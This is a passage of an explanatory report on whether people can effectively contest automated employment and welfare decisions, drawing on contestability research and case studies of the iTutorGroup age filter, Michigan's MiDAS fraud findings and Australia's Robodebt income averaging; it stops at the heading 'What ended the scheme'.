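# Do appeal and contestation rights for automated employment decisions work?

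## What a right to contest an automated decision is, and how to tell whether it works

A contestation right, or appeal right, is a legal or contractual right to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. Courts and welfare offices have long offered such rights. More recently, lawmakers have extended them to automated decisions, which are decisions about a particular person that software makes or largely determines. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which lets people contest certain decisions that software makes alone. Australia lists "contestability" among the eight voluntary principles of its AI ethics framework. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) reviewed 65 public submissions on that framework and found agreement that contestability protects individuals, but no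 consensus on what it is.

Judging whether these rights work means asking whether people who appeal a wrong decision get it corrected, whether most people who receive a wrong decision appeal, and whether appeals change how the system makes decisions. People often treat evidence on one of these questions as evidence on another.

### Hiring, gig work and unemployment benefits

In hiring, software can reject applicants before any person reads an application. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, sued the online tutoring company iTutorGroup, alleging that it programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The EEOC counted more than 200 such rejections. According to HR Dive's account of the complaint, one woman applied with her real birth date and was rejected immediately. About a day later she applied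 again, changing only her birth date to a more recent one, and was offered an interview. The company denied the allegations and agreed to pay $365,000.

Workers on gig platforms usually dispute deactivation, the suspension or removal of their access to the app. In 2021 Uber Eats told Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, that it would remove his account because his selfies kept failing a facial-recognition check. According to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, he sued, regained his account and received a payout in a settlement. Uber said its check included "robust human review". The head of Britain's equality regulator said that nobody had told Manjang the deactivation was under way or given him a clear way to challenge the technology.

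Unemployment agencies use software to look for fraud. Grant Bauserman received unemployment benefits in Michigan from October 2013 through March 2014. In October 2014, the state agency sent him and his former employer a questionnaire about earnings it suspected he had not reported (Michigan Court of Appeals, 2020). A class action later brought in his name alleged that the agency used an automated system called MiDAS to falsely accuse thousands of people of fraud and seize their paychecks and tax refunds (State of Michigan, 2022).

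Benefit decisions belong with the other two because they usually depend on what happened at work. The *Convention concerning Employment Promotion and Protection against Unemployment* (1988), a treaty of the UN's labour agency, the ILO, allows states to refuse benefits to people who deliberately contributed to their own dismissal, left a job without just cause or obtained benefits by fraud. The former employer is often a witness, as in Bauserman's case, and in the United States it can also appeal. Benefit decisions are also practical to include because unemployment insurance has formal appeals with published outcomes.

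### The steps of a successful challenge

To benefit from a challenge, a person has to learn of the decision, get the reasons and data behind it, file in time, reach a reviewer with authority to change it, win a reversal, and receive compensation for what they lost in the meantime. Failure at any step usually ends the challenge.

Many people who could challenge a decision never do. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, an influential 1980–81 article in the sociology of law by Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, divides the early stages of a dispute into "naming" (noticing an injury), "blaming" (holding someone responsible) and "claiming" (asking for redress). Automated rejection makes naming hard. The iTutorGroup applicant discovered the age filter only by running a small experiment, and few job seekers do that. Poor notice also deters people who know they have lost something from challenging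 the decision, as Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argued about American welfare systems.

Reasons alone do not get a person much further. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She understands the decision, but cannot verify the score or produce evidence against it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make a related point about technical explanations. Much of that field works on "recourse", which means telling people what to change about themselves to get a better result next time. Recourse takes the decision as correct. Contesting starts from the suspicion that it was wrong, and needs different material. The popular explanation methods show at best that a model errs somewhere in the neighbourhood of the person's data. Three kinds of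 evidence, they argue, do justify a reversal:

- the decision-maker had wrong data about the person, and the right data would change the result;
- the model left out a fact that should override its prediction;
- other models with equally good support reach the opposite conclusion about the same person.

Stewart also collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the 120 that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 where they obtained at least partial evidence about the system, and in 1 of 11 where they obtained none. This gap is weak evidence of cause, because strong cases attract good lawyers, who then get documents. Stewart also coded every case alone and settled borderline ones by asking whether the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, which partly measures how strong the case was. Stewart calls the finding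 diagnostic and attributes much of it to selection. The cases also include few routine appeals, where most people would start.

Deadlines and discouragement can also keep people from contesting a decision. In the Michigan class action, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the suit was timely only for people from whom the state had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015. This excluded people with earlier first collections from the class, whatever the merits of their claims. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation; 230 had appealed and 245 had not. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) notes that some of those who had not appealed did not know how, or expected no reply. These users had lost posts and accounts, so the survey is only a rough guide to how people behave when a job is at stake.

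A person who files in time still needs review by a human with the authority and information to change the outcome. Citron found that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right, a form of automation bias. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that reviewers need guaranteed access to the record and that the company running the system should not choose which cases they may hear. Even a successful appeal can change nothing, as in Stewart's example of a credit bureau that admits an error but leaves the record as it was.

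A further step, often missing, is to correct the fault behind the individual cases. If one software fault produced a thousand wrong decisions, reversing forty of them leaves the fault in place. Somebody has to notice that the forty are alike and have the power and motive to change the software, rule or procedure. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed. Citron explains that ordinary hearings rarely correct such faults because working out a program's logic is expensive, and American courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against its benefit. In a single hearing, they set the whole expense against one claimant's dispute, although everyone the program misjudges would benefit.

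### Where a person can take a challenge

The forum affects how many of these steps a person can get through. Internal review, by the company or agency that made the decision, is usually the cheapest route and the only one where the reviewer's own employer can fix the software, but it is also the least independent. According to Lyons and colleagues, guidance on the GDPR treats the right to contest as a right to internal review and leaves open how to carry it out. The ILO convention goes further in benefit cases, calling for a complaint to the agency, then an appeal to an independent body, with written notice of a "simple and rapid" procedure. The independent body is typically a tribunal, which can overrule the agency but generally decides only the dispute before it.

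In a regulator's complaint process, a public authority investigates and can look across many people at once. In the iTutorGroup case, for example, the EEOC (2025) says it tried to settle through its conciliation process before suing, and Stewart credits the result to evidence of a pattern across applicants, which one rejection letter could not have shown. But the regulator chooses which cases to pursue. With a lawsuit, the injured person decides whether to proceed and can win both damages and an order to change the system, but Lyons and colleagues list cost, time and ignorance of one's rights as reasons people never sue. The equality regulator and a drivers' union paid for Manjang's lawsuit.

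### Four rates

Suppose a system makes 10,000 adverse decisions and 3,000 of them are wrong. Five hundred people appeal, including 300 whose decisions were wrong. Of those 300, 240 win their appeals, and everyone else who appealed loses.

| Rate | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Take-up rate | share of adverse decisions that people contest | 500 / 10,000 = 5% |
| Reversal rate | share of contested decisions that reviewers overturn | 240 / 500 = 48% |
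| Error rate | share of all adverse decisions that were wrong, contested or not | 3,000 / 10,000 = 30% |
| Correction share | share of wrong decisions that appeals put right | 240 / 3,000 = 8% |

An agency could publish the 48% and appear open to correction while 2,760 people still had wrong decisions, 2,700 because they never appealed and 60 because they appealed and lost. The correction share is 8% because only 10% of the people with wrong decisions appealed, and 80% of those won. Reviewers who made no mistakes would raise that share only to 10%. Doubling the number of wronged people who appeal, with the same reviewers, would raise it to 16%.

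Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish decisions that are wrong about the person from decisions that are wrong about what the person's data warrant. A fraud system that flags everyone above some probability of guilt will flag some innocent people even when the data and the model are perfect, because whoever set the threshold accepted that risk. Those decisions are still wrong in the sense that matters to the innocent people, and they are included in the error rate here.

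Appeal records give the take-up rate and the reversal rate, but not the error rate, because nobody has checked the uncontested decisions. Without the error rate, the correction share can't be calculated. The US Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Appeals Reversal Rates*, for instance, gives the percentage of cases heard that were decided in favour of whoever appealed. Employers appeal too, so some of those reversals went against the worker.

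American health insurance shows how wide the resulting gap can be. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private insurers' refusals to approve treatment for people on Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older Americans. It is only a rough comparison for employment decisions, because software made only some of those refusals and doctors often help with the appeals. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of 4.1 million denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered, so appeals changed about 9% of all denials. Assuming those reversals were right, the published figures are consistent with a correction share anywhere from about 9%, if nearly all the unappealed denials were wrong, to close to 100%, if every unappealed denial was right.

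### What a high reversal rate can mean

The 48% reversal rate in the example is just as ambiguous. It could reflect a good appeal process, in which reviewers spot most of the errors that reach them. It could also reflect a bad original process. If people appealed at random and reviewers still caught 80% of errors, a 48% reversal rate would mean that 6,000 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong. Or it could reflect selective appeals, in which people appeal only if they know the decision was wrong. The example assumes some selection, since 60% of those who appealed had wrong decisions, compared with 30% of everyone. A careless reviewer who reversed 48% of cases at random would produce the same rate while correcting fewer errors and overturning some correct decisions.

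KFF suggests that insurers may have reversed denials because they should have approved the requests at the start, or because the appeals supplied paperwork that the original requests lacked. The differences between companies also have more than one possible explanation. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials and had the second-highest denial rate, which may mean its first decisions were poor. Kaiser reversed 51.0%, but its members appealed only 1.6% of denials. A later KFF brief, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, reports reversal rates of 67%, 47% and 43% in three insurance markets, again with few appeals.

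Better tests are possible with suitable data. *Reviewing Administrative Review* used nearly four million US disability-benefit decisions from 2010 to 2014 to test whether claimants appealed harsher judges' decisions more often, whether those appeals succeeded more often, and whether judges became more generous after a reversal. The system failed the second test because, on average, the appeal body did not distinguish harsh judges from lenient ones. The article suggests checking a random sample of cases where people rarely appeal even extreme decisions. A random sample is also the most direct way to estimate an error rate.

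### The case for contestation rights, and the main doubt

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes the instrumental value of contesting a decision, in fixing errors, from its intrinsic value, in respecting people's dignity. If contesting has intrinsic value, someone who loses a job because of an automated decision deserves a hearing even if the decision stands. A low correction rate doesn't refute this argument, but it is harder to maintain when most of the people affected never learn that an automated decision was made.

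The instrumental arguments depend on who appeals. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, reasons that people often know when a decision about them is mistaken, so letting them appeal uses that knowledge and costs less than re-examining every decision. This is persuasive for a false fraud accusation, since the claimant knows what she earned. It is less persuasive for a job applicant, who does not know how her score compares with anyone else's.

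Appeals may also deter poor decisions. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that adjudicators decide better when they expect appeals, so the threat can work even if few people appeal. With software, the threat applies to the people who buy and configure it. In the worked example, they would have to redo 240 of 10,000 decisions, which is a weak deterrent unless each reversal is expensive.

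Finally, challenging one decision can expose a fault that affects many others, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* describes federal courts that saw enough disability appeals to identify entrenched problems and press the agency to fix them.

One objection to such rights is that they leave the harmed person to detect the harm. A researcher who had contested the use of her own data while working at Princeton told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the process was exhausting even with her expertise, and that relying on rights this way puts an "unfair burden" on ordinary people (openparliament.ca). In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that better-off people will probably appeal more, so uncorrected errors will accumulate among the disadvantaged and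 the appeals will be a skewed sample of the errors made. He adds that human review of even simple statistical tools tends to create more mistakes than it removes, and he would prefer mandatory audits or an ombudsman.

The point about skewed samples seems right, and it especially weakens the information argument. The point about added mistakes is weaker when an appeal brings in new facts. Research comparing human judgment with statistical prediction does not settle what happens when a claimant produces a payslip the agency never had. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want an individual right in addition to system-wide regulation, so they and Huq differ mainly over whether the individual right is worth having once the audits exist. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* suggests a group right to contest AI systems. That would suit cases like iTutorGroup's,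 where the evidence was a pattern across applicants that hardly showed in any single rejection.

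## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud accusations

Agencies rarely review decisions that nobody appealed. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency did so for 62,784 fraud findings, which makes it one of the few examples where outsiders can estimate how many wrong decisions the appeals missed. All of these fraud cases began with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million system that issued fraud findings without routine human review from October 2013 to August 2015.

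Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, notes that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and that the state's auditor had found it leaving fraud penalties uncollected. The agency hired FAST Enterprises to build the software and CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, to manage the project. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), CSG urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because doing so seemed too harsh on claimants. The agency let the software make the decisions, although CSG had advised that it should only recommend them and leave the decision to an examiner. Under CSG's proposal, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval.

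### From a wage mismatch to a seized tax refund

A case usually began when MiDAS detected a discrepancy between the wages an employer had reported and the benefits a former employee had claimed. The agency's own arithmetic created some of these discrepancies. The district court explained in another ruling that the system averaged a person's income over a quarter and "spread" it across every week, even if the claimant had truthfully reported no income in some of them. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits for seven would appear to have earned wages throughout. Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs in *Cahoo*, received a notice finding that she had earned $733.45 in every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on similar averaging.

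Honest reporting could also produce a mismatch. Northern Express describes a woman whose employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each paycheck as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. She had collected $2,000 in benefits, and the state demanded $9,000.

After flagging a case, the software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, either to an online account if she had chosen electronic notices or by post to the address on file. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. An older version of the form had set out facts behind the accusation and warned that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding. The district court found that the new version did neither.

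If a claimant didn't answer in time, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. Certain choices on the form produced the same result, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. The software had no way to assess intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake. It usually issued its findings at night. The file of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, shows the final stages of her cases changing within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

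The agency then sent the claimant two notices with the same title and form number. In one, it explained why she had been ineligible for benefits, and in the other, it accused her of misleading the agency. It also sent a list of overpayments and demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, with the higher rate applying from $500. The agency billed Cole for $4,706 in benefits and a fourfold penalty of $18,824.

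She had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment with interest and, if she did not pay, arranged for the state and federal governments to intercept her tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

### Three error rates with different denominators

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from the first batch of cases the agency re-examined, in 2016. The software had decided all of these cases alone. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency overturned 20,965 of the 22,427 cases it reviewed. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) put the total at 53,633 flagged cases, so more than half still awaited review.

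A second figure comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By that May, the agency had moved on to cases that the computer had flagged but in which staff had some involvement. It had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. The review covered 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of those in which an investigator had taken part. The Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* reports that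 the agency reversed 43,928 findings in total and that the cases involved 49,910 people.

| Review | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch, computer alone (2016) | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Partial review, some staff involvement (May 2017) | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Final review, computer alone (August 2017) | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Final review, investigator involved (August 2017) | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
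| Final review, all cases | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

Later accounts often confuse these figures. In the case study *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl, a lawyer who represented claimants, applies the 93% error rate from the first batch to all of the more than 60,000 fraud determinations that MiDAS issued. Kohl and Carr both say that the state wrongly accused 40,000 people. Early in 2017, the agency had used that number for everyone whose case it was reviewing, including people whose fraud findings it later upheld.

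The reversal rate was 44% for cases with staff involvement, compared with 85% for those without. Even 44% is a poor result for a process that includes an investigator. Human involvement may have roughly halved the errors, but the two groups may have differed from the start, and the district court noted that staff could make fraud findings using the same decision rules as the software. The agency also changed its count of cases with staff involvement, from about 28,000 in May to 22,589 in August.

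Claimants could also still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. In the partial review, 72% of the reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often slow to do. Some of these claimants may therefore have misreported their wages. But the agency had accused all of them of fraud, which brought the penalty, without evidence that could support the charge.

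### Why the right of appeal did not stop the errors

Michigan's formal appeal rights were generous. According to the federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023), a claimant could ask the agency to reconsider, appeal to an administrative law judge, request a rehearing, go to a state appellate commission and finally take the case to court.

Few people appealed. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases from the period that ended in an appeal and 62,784 that nobody appealed, so about 7% were appealed. The true rate may be higher. In August 2015 the agency withdrew 8,500 cases from the judges' queue to review them itself, and it is unclear where it counted them in its final figures. If they were all fraud cases from the same period and the agency left them out of both totals, the rate was about 18%.

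Because the agency reviewed the unappealed cases, we can also estimate the share of wrong findings that appeals corrected at most. If everyone in the 4,955 cases won, appeals corrected about 10% of all the findings that were eventually overturned. If everyone in the 8,500 withdrawn cases also won, that maximum rises to about 23%. These estimates assume that the agency's review correctly identified which findings were wrong.

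People who did appeal had a good chance of success. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that, according to the state auditor, judges affirmed only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them. They reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92%, so not all of those were outright wins. By September 2015 the agency had reviewed 7,328 of the withdrawn cases and confirmed fraud in 582, also about 8%, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015). One of the people it cleared of fraud was Terri Sims of Kalamazoo, whose bill had reached about $27,000 with penalty and interest. The agency still wanted back the $6,800 she had received in benefits because it disputed her reason for leaving her job, and she had to appeal again.

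Many of the others probably never knew there was anything to appeal. According to a brief by a University of Michigan law clinic (Michigan League for Public Policy, 2020), the agency interpreted the law as allowing it to allege fraud over benefits up to six years old. It therefore accused people who had claimed as long ago as 2007, writing to the last address it had for them. Michelle Davison, another plaintiff in *Cahoo*, had moved. The post office returned her first notice in November 2014, and she gave the agency her new address in December, but it never resent the questionnaire. In January it sent a further fraud finding to the new address. She said she never received it and learned of the accusation when the state took her tax refund.

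Some plaintiffs' cases are less clear-cut. Patti Jo Cahoo, who the agency said owed $34,475, admitted deleting some of its emails and not reading letters in her online account. But she had stopped collecting benefits in June 2013, the questionnaire arrived in May 2014, and the finding came a year after that. The email alerts told her only to check her account, so it's easy to see why someone in her position would ignore them.

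People who learned of an accusation late could still ask for an appeal if they had "good cause", but the notices did not mention this. The law clinic wrote that in its experience the agency never granted such requests. In one case the agency refused even though the post office had returned its letters as undeliverable. Late appeals did not always fail, since Davison filed one after the agency had begun its review and won in May 2017.

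The backlog of appeals was another obstacle. It passed 26,000 cases of all kinds in April 2015, so even a person with a strong case could wait months. Winning did not always end the matter. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*, a woman says her husband won before a judge and weeks later received another demand, for $6,000.

### What the agency did with the judges' rulings

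The judges reversed findings and, in several cases, identified the fault. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, quotes some of these rulings. In the earliest, from April 2014, a judge cleared a landscaping worker, Robert Kester, and blamed a "glitch" in the new system. Kester had correctly reported that he quit his job, but MiDAS had evidently not used the report. In July another judge wrote that the system could not read the information the agency had gathered. A third explained in January 2015 that faxed documents went into a separate archive that MiDAS could not search. The claimant in that case had answered the agency, but the software never processed the answer.

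Each of these rulings cleared one person. The software kept making fraud findings for more than 15 months after the Kester decision. Stephen Geskey, the head of the agency's policy group, testified that he had objected to the decision rules for fraud and that nobody acted on his advice, according to the district court's 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, testified that she had not known of any "issues" with the system.

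The agency also had little financial reason to look for a common fault. Losing an appeal cost it only a penalty it should not have charged, while each finding that nobody appealed could bring in several times the disputed benefits. The state's fund of penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. That growth does not prove that officials kept the system for the money, but it means that a few thousand lost appeals did not threaten the agency financially.

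### What did bring correction

Moffett-Massey had the automated findings switched off in August 2015. By her account, staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. By then the agency also faced outside pressure from press coverage and a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, which claimants had brought that year with the United Auto Workers union and the Sugar Law Center, a legal nonprofit in Detroit. Kohl cites the software's vendor as saying the agency asked to turn the feature off only once the newspapers had made it a big enough issue. Appeals probably helped indirectly by supplying reporters and lawyers with cases and filling the judges' queue. But nothing in the court record shows that the agency changed the software in response to a particular ruling.

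In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system may not make fraud determinations and that claimants must first have a chance to rebut the allegation. Moffett-Massey replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. In November the department formally found that the practice violated federal regulations.

Switching off the feature did not help people already accused. The agency reviewed the first batch of their cases after Michigan congressman Sander Levin pressed for an inquiry, and Levin then demanded that it review all the rest. The federal government could have withheld $100 million from Michigan if the state did not re-examine the cases, according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*.

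The *Zynda* settlement of February 2017 made the full review binding and required the agency to suspend collection in the meantime. The agency agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and delay collection while an appeal was pending, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* adds that the plaintiffs won two years of progress reports.

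The state complied unevenly at first. On January 11, 2017, a federal judge had already ordered it to stop collecting from people in the affected group. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency kept taking a quarter of Jason Doss's pay from Ford, including $196.36 on the day after the settlement. It had taken a total of more than $14,000 from him.

The review produced $20.8 million in refunds but left 18,856 fraud findings in place. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency still treated unappealed findings as final and was still taking money from some of the people concerned.

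### Bauserman and the damages

Refunds did not compensate people for bankruptcies, lost homes or years of bad credit. In 2015, Grant Bauserman and two others filed a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, seeking damages for the seizures themselves. They argued that the state had taken property without due process.

Michigan law gave people six months to file a claim against the state or give notice of one, and the courts first had to decide whether that period began with the agency's notice or with the seizure of property. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that it began with the seizure, which helped people who had never seen a notice. Bauserman and Teddy Broe had met the deadline, but the third plaintiff, Karl Williams, had not.

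The second question was whether people could get damages for a violation of the state constitution when no statute provided for them. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* that they could, unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) notes that the court had never before allowed such damages. The case would have ended if the court had counted a right to appeal as an adequate remedy.

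Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, separate from the $20.8 million in refunds. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people would share the money, which is an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said all of them would receive more than they had lost, with extra for those who had suffered a traumatic event as a result.

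That group is small compared with the 49,910 people in the agency's review. The time limit excluded some people, and others may have missed the April 2023 deadline for claim forms. But many had never lost any money. In the partial review of 2017, the agency owed a refund in only 13% of the cases it reversed. In the other cases, it often owed nothing because it had never collected the penalty.

The parallel federal suit, *Cahoo*, went worse for claimants. The trial court refused to let it proceed as a class action, and in 2023 the federal appeals court granted immunity to the last two agency officials in the case. It noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before the state took any money, and held that no earlier case had clearly established that such procedures were inadequate. The officials' defence therefore relied partly on appeal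 rights that few people had managed to use. The claims against two contractors remained open.

### Changes since 2015

The software still flagged cases after August 2015, but trained staff had to make the fraud findings. The Michigan Legislature's *HB4982* (2016) requires additional notice and examination before the agency can find fraud, and findings can no longer rest solely on a discrepancy that a computer has identified. Kohl says that the law clinic's students testified and helped develop legislation, and that the state also cut the penalty from 400% to 100% of the disputed benefits, still among the highest in the country.

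Problems with collection returned during the pandemic. *Saunders*, a class action filed in January 2022, alleged that the agency had demanded repayment of benefits before determining whether claimants had appealed, or had done so in time. The agency had promised in 2017 not to collect while people appealed, but that promise covered only fraud findings, and *Saunders* concerned overpayments more broadly. The agency settled the case for $55 million, in an agreement affecting more than 23,000 workers. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025) says that the agency will now wait to collect until people have exhausted their appeals and had a chance to request a waiver.

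The same announcement says the agency added six advocates to a programme that gives workers and employers free help with appeals, and rewrote its instructions in plain language. The agency is also replacing MiDAS, at a cost Bridge Michigan put at $78 million, with a system that will automate the handling of protests and appeals. Few people who have just lost a job can pay a lawyer, so the advocates address one of the main weaknesses of the old process. But they can only help claimants who know they have something to appeal, so the agency's return to sending notices by post may matter at least as much.

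It is unclear whether more wronged people now appeal. The 2025 announcement gives no number of appeals or reversals. The agency reported with its 2017 review that judges reversed or modified 41% of its decisions of all kinds in the year ending September 2016. That is far below the rate for MiDAS fraud findings, but it includes ordinary eligibility disputes, so it does not show how much the fraud findings improved. To measure that improvement, the agency would need to report appeals of fraud findings separately and re-examine a sample of uncontested findings, as it once did under pressure.

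## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the tribunal rulings it survived

Michigan's judges cleared people one at a time, and a few of the judges identified a fault in MiDAS. In hundreds of cases, members of an Australian tribunal rejected the arithmetic behind Robodebt, a national programme for recovering welfare debts, but the government kept using it.

Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and went online in September 2016. The Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, ran it through its welfare arm, Centrelink, while the Department of Social Services oversaw the policy. The fullest account is the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Commissioner Catherine Holmes.

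### How averaging produced debts

Centrelink calculates benefits each fortnight from the earnings recipients report. The tax office instead recorded the total each employer had paid a person over a period of up to a year. Under Robodebt, software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's actual income in each one, a method called income averaging.

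A worker might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose her job and be unemployed for the next 13. She claims benefits while unemployed and correctly reports no income. If the employer's record covers the whole year, the software divides her total earnings of A$13,000 by 26 and credits her with A$500 in every fortnight. Because benefits fall as earnings rise, she seems to have been overpaid in all 13 fortnights when she was out of work. The average also understates what she earned while working, but she claimed no benefits then, so the two errors don't cancel out.

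Exact employment dates would have prevented the error in this example, since A$13,000 divided by 13 gives the right answer, but they would not have helped a casual worker whose hours kept changing. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging also works badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

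The department had matched its records against tax data before Robodebt. Tribunal president Emilios Kyrou explained in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024) that a compliance officer used to examine the most suspicious files and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, recipients got an income figure and had to disprove it. If they didn't reply, or the department found their explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed they owed the money. It added a 10% "recovery fee" and took the total from their benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so disproving a debt could mean finding payslips from five or six years earlier.

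A mismatch in annual totals is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, which determines whether they were overpaid. The department's own lawyers advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, but the government went ahead without changing the law.

The royal commission's report, in an extract reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, describes a plan to apply the process to some 866,857 possible discrepancies. Estimates of how many people the scheme harmed differ. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, while The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered about A$750 million from 381,000 people. The smaller number excludes people who received a debt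 notice but never paid.

### What happened when people appealed

A recipient could ask the department for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. Welfare cases had two tiers. At the first tier, the tribunal held private hearings with only the recipient present and did not publish its decisions, for privacy and historical reasons. Either side could then ask for a second-tier hearing, which the department had to attend. The tribunal usually published its second-tier decisions.

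According to royal commission figures cited by Kyrou, the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted it. In the 431 decisions that questioned it, members were not satisfied that the department had calculated the debt accurately, and some held that the debts were unlawful. Members therefore rejected averaging in about four-fifths of the decisions that addressed the question.

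Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of the most important of these rulings in March 2017. Before ruling, he put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaging was unlawful, finding that averaged tax data could neither prove an overpayment nor create a debt in law.

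The department decided that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling. It did not appeal any of the other adverse decisions to the second tier either, because its lawyers concluded that those decisions contained no error of law. But if Carney had made no legal error, the department had no lawful basis for averaging in the next case. The department may also have had another reason not to appeal. According to advice from May 2018, a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and risk undermining the whole approach.

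The department justified carrying on by pointing out that not every tribunal member rejected averaging. Such a split is normally a reason to seek an authoritative ruling, but only the department had an incentive to do so, because the recipients who won already had what they wanted. A first-tier decision also settled only one person's debt. It did not bind the member who heard the next case, who might not even know about it. Kyrou says the department failed to tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling in later cases, as it should have under the government's duty to act as a "model litigant".

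Senior officials knew little about the rulings. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the royal commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme, The New Daily reported. The tribunal made about 13,000 decisions a year, and Holmes found that neither department had a system for picking out the important ones. The department's secretary had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, but staff never told the secretary about the Robodebt rulings.

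### What ended the scheme

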